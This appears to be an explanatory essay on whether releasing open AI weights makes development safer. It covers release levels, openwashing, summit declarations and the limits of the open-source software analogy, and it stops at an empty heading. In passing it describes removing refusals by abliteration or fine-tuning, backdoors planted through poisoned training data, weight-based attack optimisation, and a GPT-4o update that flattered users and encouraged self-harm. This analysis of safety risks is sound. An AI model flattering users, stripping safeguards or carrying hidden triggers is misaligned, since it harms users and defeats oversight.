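# Does open-sourcing AI systems make their development safer? Openness, transparency and safeguards

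## What does a company release when it opens an AI system, and how is that different from transparency?

Most of the AI systems in the news are language models, programs that continue a piece of text and can thereby answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Some companies keep a model on their own computers and rent out access. Others let anyone download the model, and commonly call this "open source". Companies also differ in transparency, which usually means how much they tell the public about how they built and tested a model. Governments have endorsed both openness and transparency at international summits, and many companies argue that openness makes AI safer. Critics answer that anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards (measures against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests) and that the developer can never recall it. Judging this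 argument requires knowing what companies release when they open a model.

### What a model is made of

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of 36 trillion for Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen.

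The result is a very large file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. If each weight takes four bits, as NVIDIA lists for the earlier Kimi K3, the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody can read such a file like a computer program, because no line in it states what the model knows or what it will refuse.

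Training data is the material the model learned from. In the model card for its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) describes a very large first batch of public internet text and licensed collections, and a second batch of questions with answers, which its researchers produced partly by hand and partly by machine. Training code is the software used to train the model, including all its settings. It differs from inference code, which runs the finished model. A downloaded model can't be used without inference code.

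Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples. It takes much less computing power than the original training because the weights already encode the language and most of the knowledge. BOE, a Chinese display maker, built a model for its factories by fine-tuning Chinese open models on its own production-line data. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to stop refusing them.

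### Levels of access

At the most closed level, a company lets only its own staff use a model and keeps full control over it. Outsiders cannot inspect or change the model, and they must rely on the company to tell them whether it exists and what it can do.

At the next level of openness, the company hosts the model and lets people use it through a chat window or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Outsiders can then send the model prompts and study its answers, which is enough to find many faults, but they can't access the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

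Verification is weak at this level, because a tester cannot be sure which model is answering. When it launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026, DeepSeek told customers that requests for the older V4-Flash would temporarily go to the new model, and that requests for the larger V4-Pro would follow from 14 September (DeepSeek, 2026). If a company made such a switch without announcing it, outside researchers comparing this month's results with last month's would unknowingly be comparing two different models.

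Some developers also offer hosted fine-tuning. A customer uploads examples, the developer runs the extra training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the altered copy without receiving its weights. Outsiders can change the model's behavior and measure how it responds to retraining, but they cannot inspect its internals. The developer can screen the uploaded examples, test the altered copy before serving it, and delete it afterwards.

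Zhang places the critical boundary at the release of downloadable weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, record what happens inside it, change any of them, and pass on copies. This improves verification in one respect, because the file does not change and two laboratories can test the identical model years apart. But unlike a developer that only hosts its model, one that releases the weights cannot see who uses the model, correct faults in copies already downloaded, or withdraw those copies.

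The company retains only a licence, which it can enforce legally but not technically. According to DeepSeek's model card for V4, people who use the model through the company's programming interface are subject to its terms of service, while those who download the weights are subject to the MIT License, a short standard text that permits practically any use. Moonshot attaches its own licence to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

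Anyone can download a very large open model, but in practice only people who can afford the hardware gain full control of it. A model with trillions of weights needs many specialised chips to run at a useful speed. In a survey of 1,411 developers reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 per cent named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other. Smaller open models can run on a single chip.

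The most open level adds the training code and the data. Outsiders need both to check how a model came to be as it is. Moonshot, for instance, announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anybody with the weights can measure how well the model hacks, but without the data, nobody outside Moonshot can check what the company took out. Mozilla's report cites a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Even with a release this complete, repeating the training would take a supercomputer. The developer keeps as much control as it would after releasing the weights alone, because the weights are the part that matters for control.

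Real releases do not always fit a single level. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability and gave access to selected organisations. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its flagship "open" model, on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, so the model was closed for up to twelve days.

### "Open source" and openwashing

In ordinary software, "open source" means that users receive the human-readable code and may use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition for software, published version 1.0 of an equivalent for AI in October 2024, after two years of work. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) lists the same four freedoms for AI systems. Weights alone do not qualify, because the release candidate of the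 Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires that open-source weights come with the code used to derive them and with "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The main dispute was over whether a description of the training data could stand in for the data itself. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' argument that a model is not truly open source unless its data is public too, because without the data nobody can fully reproduce the model or examine its security. OSI replied that training sets contain material covered by privacy law, copyright, trade secrecy and other rights that vary by country. Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* calls distributing such collections internationally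 "an endless nightmare". Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers went on training on everything else. BigDATAwire (2024) quoted Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, admitting to "the occasional heated exchange" along the way and describing the result as a starting point.

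On safety, the critics seem right on a narrow point. A good description of the training data may let a skilled team build a similar model, but it will not establish whether a particular document, such as a paper on pathogens, was in the training set, and an auditor may need to know that. OSI's practical worry also looks sound. The dispute matters less in practice, however, because the leading releases do not meet even the weaker requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information OSI asks for. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. DeepSeek's card for V4 names types of data but no specific datasets.

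Critics call it "openwashing" when a company claims the credit of open source for a system that is mostly closed. Meta's Llama models became the standard example. Meta promoted them as open source but released them under its own modified licence and did not disclose its data sources. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* judged this to be at odds with the Open Source AI Definition. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), the definition is valuable chiefly because it rules out such systems.

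The charge is weaker against a company that states plainly what it is publishing, and the loose usage is now so common that People's Daily Online tells its readers that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights. The usage does harm when people apply arguments about open-source software to open weights without noticing the difference. Programmers can find flaws in open-source software by reading the code, whereas open weights are a file of numbers that they can test and probe but not read.

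### Release and transparency

Transparency here means disclosing how a developer built, tested and governs a model. Developers usually do this in a system card or model card, a published report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers publish a card without releasing the weights, some release the weights without a card, and others do both or neither.

| | Little safety reporting | Extensive safety reporting |
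|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | DeepSeek V4 (April 2026): weights under the MIT License, model card without safety test results | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025): downloadable weights, with published tests of its potential for biological misuse |
| **Closed** | Moonshot's uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026): kept in-house, known from a hacking score | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): available only as a hosted service, with a published safety evaluation |

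DeepSeek's card for V4 covers architecture, size, licences, intended uses and, in general terms, data. Outsiders can do almost anything with the model, but the card includes nothing about how it behaved in safety tests. Some of that information came later from Concordia AI, a safety organisation that DeepSeek commissioned to assess an updated V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. The assessment appeared on 26 November, ten weeks after the date DeepSeek had set for redirecting V4-Pro requests to a newer model. A late assessment of the family is still useful because downloaded copies of V4-Pro keep running regardless of which model DeepSeek serves, whereas for a purely hosted model it would have come too late to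 help most users.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. According to Zhang, the company found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its frontier closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that other open models of the time did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new capabilities for biological misuse, and published the weights anyway. Its report did not make the model safer, but it gave outsiders something specific to object to.

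Zhang notes that, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is a franker disclosure than many readers would expect from a company selling a product. Someone who downloads a model does not get the developer's specialists or their conclusions with it. But readers of Anthropic's evaluation cannot repeat the tests on the weights, so they have to trust that the company ran them well and left out nothing important.

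The uncut Kimi is an extreme case because Moonshot never offered it to the public. It became known because Moonshot compared it with the model it did release. Constantin reports that on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 per cent. These are Moonshot's own figures, and they illustrate why publishing such results is useful. Without them, readers might be reassured to hear that Moonshot had removed the hacking data, and not know that the released model still solves more than twice as many of the tasks as its predecessor.

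### Who publishes open weights, and why

In late 2026 the leading publishers of open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Hugging Face, the website where developers post and download models, hosts more than three million of them. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report, lists Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek among the models holding most of the top places by popularity. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the site's downloads over a year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to become the most capable open-weight model once its weights were released, ahead of rivals from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. The best open models trail the best closed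 ones by some months. American companies also publish open weights, including the chipmaker Nvidia with its Nemotron models, and Brand and Lambert's October survey, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), has "American-made models" in its headline.

Companies can give away a model that is very expensive to make because they sell services alongside it. Most users cannot or will not run a model of this size themselves, so they pay for hosting, which the developer is well placed to provide. People's Daily Online lists hosted use, platforms for AI agents and fine-tuning services as the sources of income. DeepSeek's launch post for V4.1-Flash links to the free weights and, on the same page, advertises lower prices for its hosted service and invites customers planning installations of 2,000 chips to get in touch. A popular model also attracts more developers. They have built more than 170,000 derivative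 models on Qwen, and each gives the next developer a small reason to start from Qwen too. Nvidia's interest is presumably in selling the chips needed to run free models.

The Chinese state has its own reasons for supporting open releases. Its media present open weights as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries at low cost, and often cite Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore built with Alibaba. These outlets are promoting the government's position, but the influence they describe is real, because a country that builds its national model on Qwen has chosen to rely on Chinese technology.

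Such motives can change. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted that the release went against a recent trend of Chinese laboratories moving away from open source. By October, Brand and Lambert were describing a Chinese proposal to require government approval before companies share frontier models abroad, though with automatic approval for open-source technology. A company or government that changes its mind can withhold the next model but can do nothing about existing copies of the last one.

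## What have international AI summits agreed about openness and transparency?

Governments began holding summits on advanced AI in November 2023, and most of these meetings have ended in a joint declaration. The declarations partly support the view that openness makes AI safer. Governments have agreed several times that AI companies should be transparent, and they have given safety as a reason. They have also come to endorse open-source AI, but mainly because it helps the technology spread and lets people adapt it. Among the main summit texts up to the end of 2026, only the Paris Call of November 2026 connects open weights with safety, and it does so in a subordinate clause of a sentence about the danger of safeguards being removed.

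### Transparency at Bletchley and Seoul

Both the United States and China attended the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the countries encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. A company can be transparent about its plans by publishing a policy, without disclosing any of its model's test results. The countries went a little further in their agenda for later work, which includes "increased transparency by private actors" developing frontier AI. The declaration does not mention open source, and it uses the word "open" only once, where the countries promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions.

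The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three government texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In one, national leaders called for cooperation on the science of AI safety "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The phrase describes how governments and their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, should deal with one another, and does not endorse open models. The leaders had in mind exchanging evaluations, monitoring incidents and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate".

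A day later, a larger group of ministers in Seoul put transparency first in a list of principles for AI safety and security, and encouraged developers to promote it throughout a system's life. No other summit text links transparency to safety so plainly. The ministers treated open models differently, accepting that governments have a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which include open-weight models that anyone can download. They also promised small firms, universities and individuals easier access to "AI-related resources", but under the heading of innovation.

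### What companies promised to publish

Companies also made their own commitments around these meetings. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies for Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

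In Seoul a month later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government said they came from the United States, China and the Middle East, among other places, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. It also said they had agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the clause on transparency. The companies agreed to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out their other commitments, which include assessing a model's risks "as appropriate, before and during training". They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their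 home governments.

In this clause, sixteen AI companies accepted that some disclosures make AI more dangerous. They sensibly agreed to publish by default and share sensitive information with a smaller audience. The weakness is that each company decides for itself when an exception applies. The clause also has no bearing on open release, since a company can honour it in full while keeping its weights secret.

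The easiest promise to check was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will measure the risks of its frontier models. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers that had not yet published one would do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some companies did. An early comparison by the evaluation group METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered three such policies. All three companies had set conditions for halting development or deployment and intended to explore some form of outside or board-level oversight. They also kept the right to revise their policies as they learned more, so a company could publish a strict framework and later loosen it without breaking its promise to publish.

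It is harder to establish how many of the sixteen met the deadline, because the commitments did not make anyone responsible for checking. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed up by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, but it does not show which of them had published anything.

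At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These cover anonymised statistics on how people use AI and better testing of models in many languages. Multilingual testing could matter for safety if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a language its developer hardly tested. Otherwise the promises concern the economy and the quality of service, and a company could keep both without disclosing any dangerous capabilities. It is also hard to credit the summit with the usage statistics that have appeared, since Anthropic, for one, had been publishing such figures in its Economic Index since 2025.

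### Open source as a way to spread AI

Open models first appeared in a summit declaration in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The signatories based their actions on science, "solutions" and policy standards, and said the solutions would focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). One of their priorities was AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but they did not claim that openness produces safety or the reverse. In their paragraph on trust and safety, they promised further work on transparency but did not mention open models.

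Supporters of openness could find a stronger argument in the passage on a new initiative for public-interest AI. The initiative is to support projects in "openness and transparency", as well as data, auditing, computing power, talent and finance, to build a "trustworthy AI ecosystem". This comes close to saying that openness makes AI safer, but trustworthiness can mean many things besides safety, and openness is only one of the fields listed.

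A year later, in New Delhi, governments were more specific about what they expected from open source. In the declaration released by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they agreed that open-source AI applications and other accessible approaches can, "where appropriate", contribute to the "scalability, replicability, and adaptability" of AI systems. These are benefits of being easy to copy and alter, and the sentence appears in a passage on economic growth and social good. An application is a program built with a model, so on a strict reading the governments took no position on releasing the weights of frontier models.

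The New Delhi declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI covers voluntary industry measures, technical solutions, policy frameworks and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The passage does not mention open source, though the declaration addresses it elsewhere. The declaration does not mention transparency at all. At Bletchley, a little over two years earlier, governments had asked for transparency but had not addressed open source.

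APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States and China, discussed the subject at two meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. In their statement of 23 July, digital ministers encouraged APEC's members to support "open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance". They also noted the role of "trusted open-source approaches" in fostering innovation (APEC, 2026). The next day, a high-level forum on AI adopted APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which repeats the sentence encouraging this support word for word.

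Security assurance generally means evidence, from testing and review, that a system will resist attack. APEC's members chose to support open-source projects that have such evidence. They did not suggest that openness makes a project secure. If anything, their condition implies that some open projects are not secure enough to support. In the forum's statement, the sentence appears under innovation, and a separate paragraph covers secure development. Neither Chengdu statement mentions transparency.

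### Speeches and the Wuzhen initiative

At the 2025 Paris summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired it, called for open-source systems that would strengthen trust and transparency. He came closer than the summit's declaration to the argument that openness makes AI safer, but this was one leader's opinion, and leaders can speak more freely in speeches than in texts that dozens of delegations have to accept.

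Even in speeches, leaders link openness to safety less often than one might expect. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) summarises President Xi Jinping's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi encouraged open source as a help to innovation, industry and practical use, and separately called for AI to be kept secure and under human control. By this account, he did not present openness as a safety measure, although he had good reason to, since Chinese companies lead the world in publishing open weights.

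On 4 November 2026, an 18-point initiative on open AI followed at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. It came from the summit's organiser, the World Internet Conference, and is not an agreement between governments. The organiser has its headquarters in Beijing and became an international organisation in 2022 (World Internet Conference, 2025). The initiators were the mobile operators' association GSMA, two Chinese internet bodies, the research institute Zhijiang Lab, and the companies Tencent and Alibaba. Alibaba has a commercial stake in the subject because it publishes the Qwen models. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) reports about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, but their attendance did not commit their governments to the initiative.

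唐's Xinhua report *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识* (2026) lists the initiative's four headings: openness and development, security and trust, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. The main argument for openness is fairness. Only a few countries and companies can develop the largest models, which may create a new digital divide, according to 金融界's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026), citing state television. The organisers therefore call on countries to share computing power and data, set up a seed fund for open source, and help poorer countries build on open foundations.

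These reports give only the heading on safety and none of the points beneath it, so it is unclear whether the organisers think openness makes AI safer. The separate heading for security suggests that they see it as a separate task. Some attendees were more direct. 陈 (2026), in *乌镇新声*, quotes Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, who acknowledged that open source may amplify some security risks. DeepSeek is therefore exploring a system that grades models and moderately restricts particular capabilities in the open ones. Feng Wen, chief architect at the developer MiniMax, replied in effect that open models are also getting better at defending against cyberattacks.

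### The Paris Call

Five days after the Wuzhen initiative, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories went further on transparency than those of any earlier summit, including Bletchley, where governments had asked to hear about companies' plans. In the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results.

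The promise leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive, and developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Macron was less guarded in a message reproduced in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), where he claimed that everyone present had committed to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models.

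The sentence on open weights appears among the developers' undertakings. They acknowledge the risk that people will remove or get around safeguards, including by "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They add that the response to this risk should not sacrifice "the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". No earlier summit text had named safety as a benefit of open weights.

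It is still a modest claim. "Safety purposes" most naturally means that researchers can use open weights to study how models fail and to test defences. Someone can accept that and still think that releasing the most capable models does more harm than good. The drafters put a benefit and a risk into one sentence without weighing them against each other. Open weights also fit awkwardly with the rest of the text. For example, developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", but a downloaded copy is outside the developer's control.

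Accounts of who signed differ. The Dutch government, itself a signatory, lists nine countries and nine companies. Stanciuc omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Both lists include some publishers of open weights, including Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. Neither list includes Google, Meta or the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Chinese companies' open models are now the most capable and among the most popular, but these companies did not join the signatories in acknowledging the risk of safeguards being removed.

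### Who signed, and what it commits them to

None of these texts is a treaty or sets a penalty for ignoring it. At New Delhi, governments described nearly every initiative they mentioned as voluntary, and APEC's members only "encourage" one another. The Paris Call is worded more firmly. Its signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this commitment is only as binding as those standards. Stanciuc notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document lacks force.

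| Text | Signatories | US | China | Transparency of companies | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Encouraged | Not mentioned |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Sharing of information on models, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Encouraged | "Publicly available" models treated as a risk to manage |
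| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | A general aim | Endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Applications endorsed, "where appropriate" |
| APEC, July 2026 | APEC's members, collectively | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Endorsed, with "strong security assurance" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies (Dutch list) | No | No | Developers commit to disclose | Benefits and risks acknowledged |

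The United States and the United Kingdom attended the 2025 Paris summit but declined to sign its statement. Both joined the New Delhi declaration a year later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign it.

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier models, so the texts that both countries support matter most in practice. Of these, they asked companies to be transparent only in the Bletchley text. In New Delhi and Chengdu, they agreed to encourage open source, with conditions, but left out transparency.

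## Does letting outsiders study and change a model make it safer?

The signatories of the Paris Call said open-weight development has benefits for "safety purposes" but did not explain how it produces them. Technology companies had already offered an explanation in a July 2026 open letter, which compares open weights to open-source software, where anyone can read the code, report a flaw and propose a fix. The comparison holds better for finding flaws than for fixing them, and it fails when the person running a model doesn't want the flaw fixed. Open weights have still supported a good deal of safety research, much of it on models far smaller than frontier models.

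### The open letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July with 25 signatures, is mostly about cost, competition and American leadership. On safety, the signers concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say closed models are not safe by default either, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that when a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. They argue that open weights let a broad community examine how a model behaves, identify its vulnerabilities, and develop and improve safeguards. They conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They also make a separate argument that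 defenders against cyberattacks need capable open models.

Outsiders may find flaws in a model that its developer misses. A developer's own staff test for the failures they think of, and they are also trying to launch a product. Outsiders know other languages and specialities, and some are eager to prove the company wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the benefits of openness that researchers can catch discrepancies between a developer's claims and a model's actual behaviour, and that regulators and civil society can help check them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, agree that a wider pool of testers makes it more likely that someone finds a harmful flaw, "though this is not guaranteed".

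Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, which had 235 signers on 2 August. By early September Microsoft had closed the list at more than 270. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open weights. PPC Land cites an Axios report, published four days before the letter, that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models.

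Many signers besides the chipmaker Nvidia stand to gain. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run open models, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back young companies that want to avoid paying frontier prices. An early report, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would profit most from a crackdown. The split between open and closed companies was less neat than it looked on the first day, because OpenAI and Google both appear in the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), though Anthropic does not.

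The argument may still be right, but the signers offer no figures on flaws found or repaired, only the precedent of open-source software. Openness makes software safer only if someone looks at the software, recognises a flaw and can repair it, and the repair reaches the people who run it. Two well-documented cases show how reliably that happens.

### Looking for flaws

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections between websites and their visitors. One of its features lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message for the other side to echo. The message includes its own length, which OpenSSL's programmers forgot to check. This mistake, known as the Heartbleed bug, let an attacker send a nearly empty message, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive that much of whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or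 encryption keys.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs the bug's history. OpenSSL released the faulty code on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the bug on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, and an estimated 24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites came to depend on it.

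Anyone could review OpenSSL's code, but the project needed funding to make sure that somebody did. Steve Marquess, a founding partner of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, told Communications of the ACM that publishing code achieves little when nobody is free or motivated to read it. His foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. After Heartbleed, 19 companies pledged almost $4 million for critical open-source projects, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, according to OpenForum Europe.

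Open models attract far more attention than OpenSSL did. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counts 22,883 research papers that used at least one open-weight language model, more than half of the studies it covers from the era of such models. Many of these papers presumably use a model as a tool without auditing it. The attention is also uneven. Meta's models, chiefly the Llama family, appear in 15,126 of the papers and DeepSeek's in 3,815. Where the size was known, the models averaged 24.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers pick models they can afford to run, so the most capable open models, in which an unnoticed flaw would matter most, may get little outside scrutiny.

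### Recognising a flaw

In March 2024 Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to his Linux machine had slowed from 0.3 seconds to about 0.8. He traced the delay to xz, a widely used compression tool, and showed that someone had hidden code in it that probably let an intruder into the machine (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The Intercept (2024) reports that the culprit, who went by the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project since at least late 2021 and had earned enough trust to add code without anyone's approval. For years xz had depended on a single maintainer working in his own time, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

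This case supports both sides of the argument. The project's openness to strangers gave the attacker a way in. It also let Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, use the code to trace a half-second delay to the malicious instructions before most Linux distributions had adopted them. Without the delay as a clue, reading the public source code might not have revealed the backdoor, because one part existed only in the packaged release files and the rest was disguised among test data.

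With open weights, a researcher can observe a model's odd behaviour but cannot trace it to a line of code. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that the benefits of open-source software do not carry over directly, because weights, unlike source code, have no clear link to behaviour. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor in a model by adding poisoned documents, often only a few, to its training data. A stranger can do the same by posting poisoned text on a website that developers collect from. Publishing the data is of limited help because there is far too much of it to inspect closely. Even if someone finds the poisoned documents, it is hard to prove who put them there.

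Users also cannot confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. With ordinary software, they can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the official version, a check meant to catch mismatches like the one the xz attacker exploited. But training a frontier model twice on the same data produces different weights, and very few organisations could afford the second run. Zingg and colleagues describe methods for proving how a developer trained a model, including training it inside tamper-resistant hardware, but these methods have worked only for small models and for fine-tuning.

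A table in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a better comparison than the letter. It likens open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can install and test without seeing the source code. It likens models to open-source software only if they are released with their data and training code, and hardly any leading developer releases models that way.

Having the weights lets researchers test a model better. They can record its internal activity and calculate which small changes to a prompt would push it towards a forbidden answer. Attackers can make the same calculation, and Zingg and colleagues found that access to weights in particular can raise the success rate of attacks.

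Outsiders can find some failures of closed models without access to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The signers' point about undetectable failures is stronger for a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers, since outsiders are unlikely to type that phrase by chance. Access to the weights gives researchers more ways to look for the trigger, but doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

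### Repairing a model

OpenSSL's programmers fixed the Heartbleed bug by adding a check that discards a message if its stated length exceeds its actual length. Other programmers could read the new code and see that it worked.

Nobody has a comparable repair for a model. The cheap methods are unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, and fine-tuning on examples of safe behavior. Zingg and colleagues judge that neither is robust. A filter on the model's answers works only while the person running the model leaves it on. A thorough repair would probably mean retraining, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. So outsiders who find a serious flaw in an open model usually depend on its developer to remove the flaw from the next version, much as they would with a closed model.

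Outsiders do attempt partial repairs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that people can add to a fine-tuned open model without retraining it. The patch addresses a common accident in which a company downloads a model that someone else fine-tuned for programming or customer service, without knowing that the fine-tuning weakened its safety training. The researchers ranked open models of one to two billion weights on Hugging Face by how many derivatives others had built on them, then picked typically three or four fine-tuned versions of each. They included some that people had deliberately trained on harmful data or stripped of refusals.

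Such a patch requires access to the weights, and a company that runs its own copy of the model could not get the same fix from a hosted service. The patch helps a careful company that wants a safer model, but it does nothing about people who deliberately remove the model's refusals. Part of the damage it repairs exists only because the weights were open to change.

### Getting the repair to users

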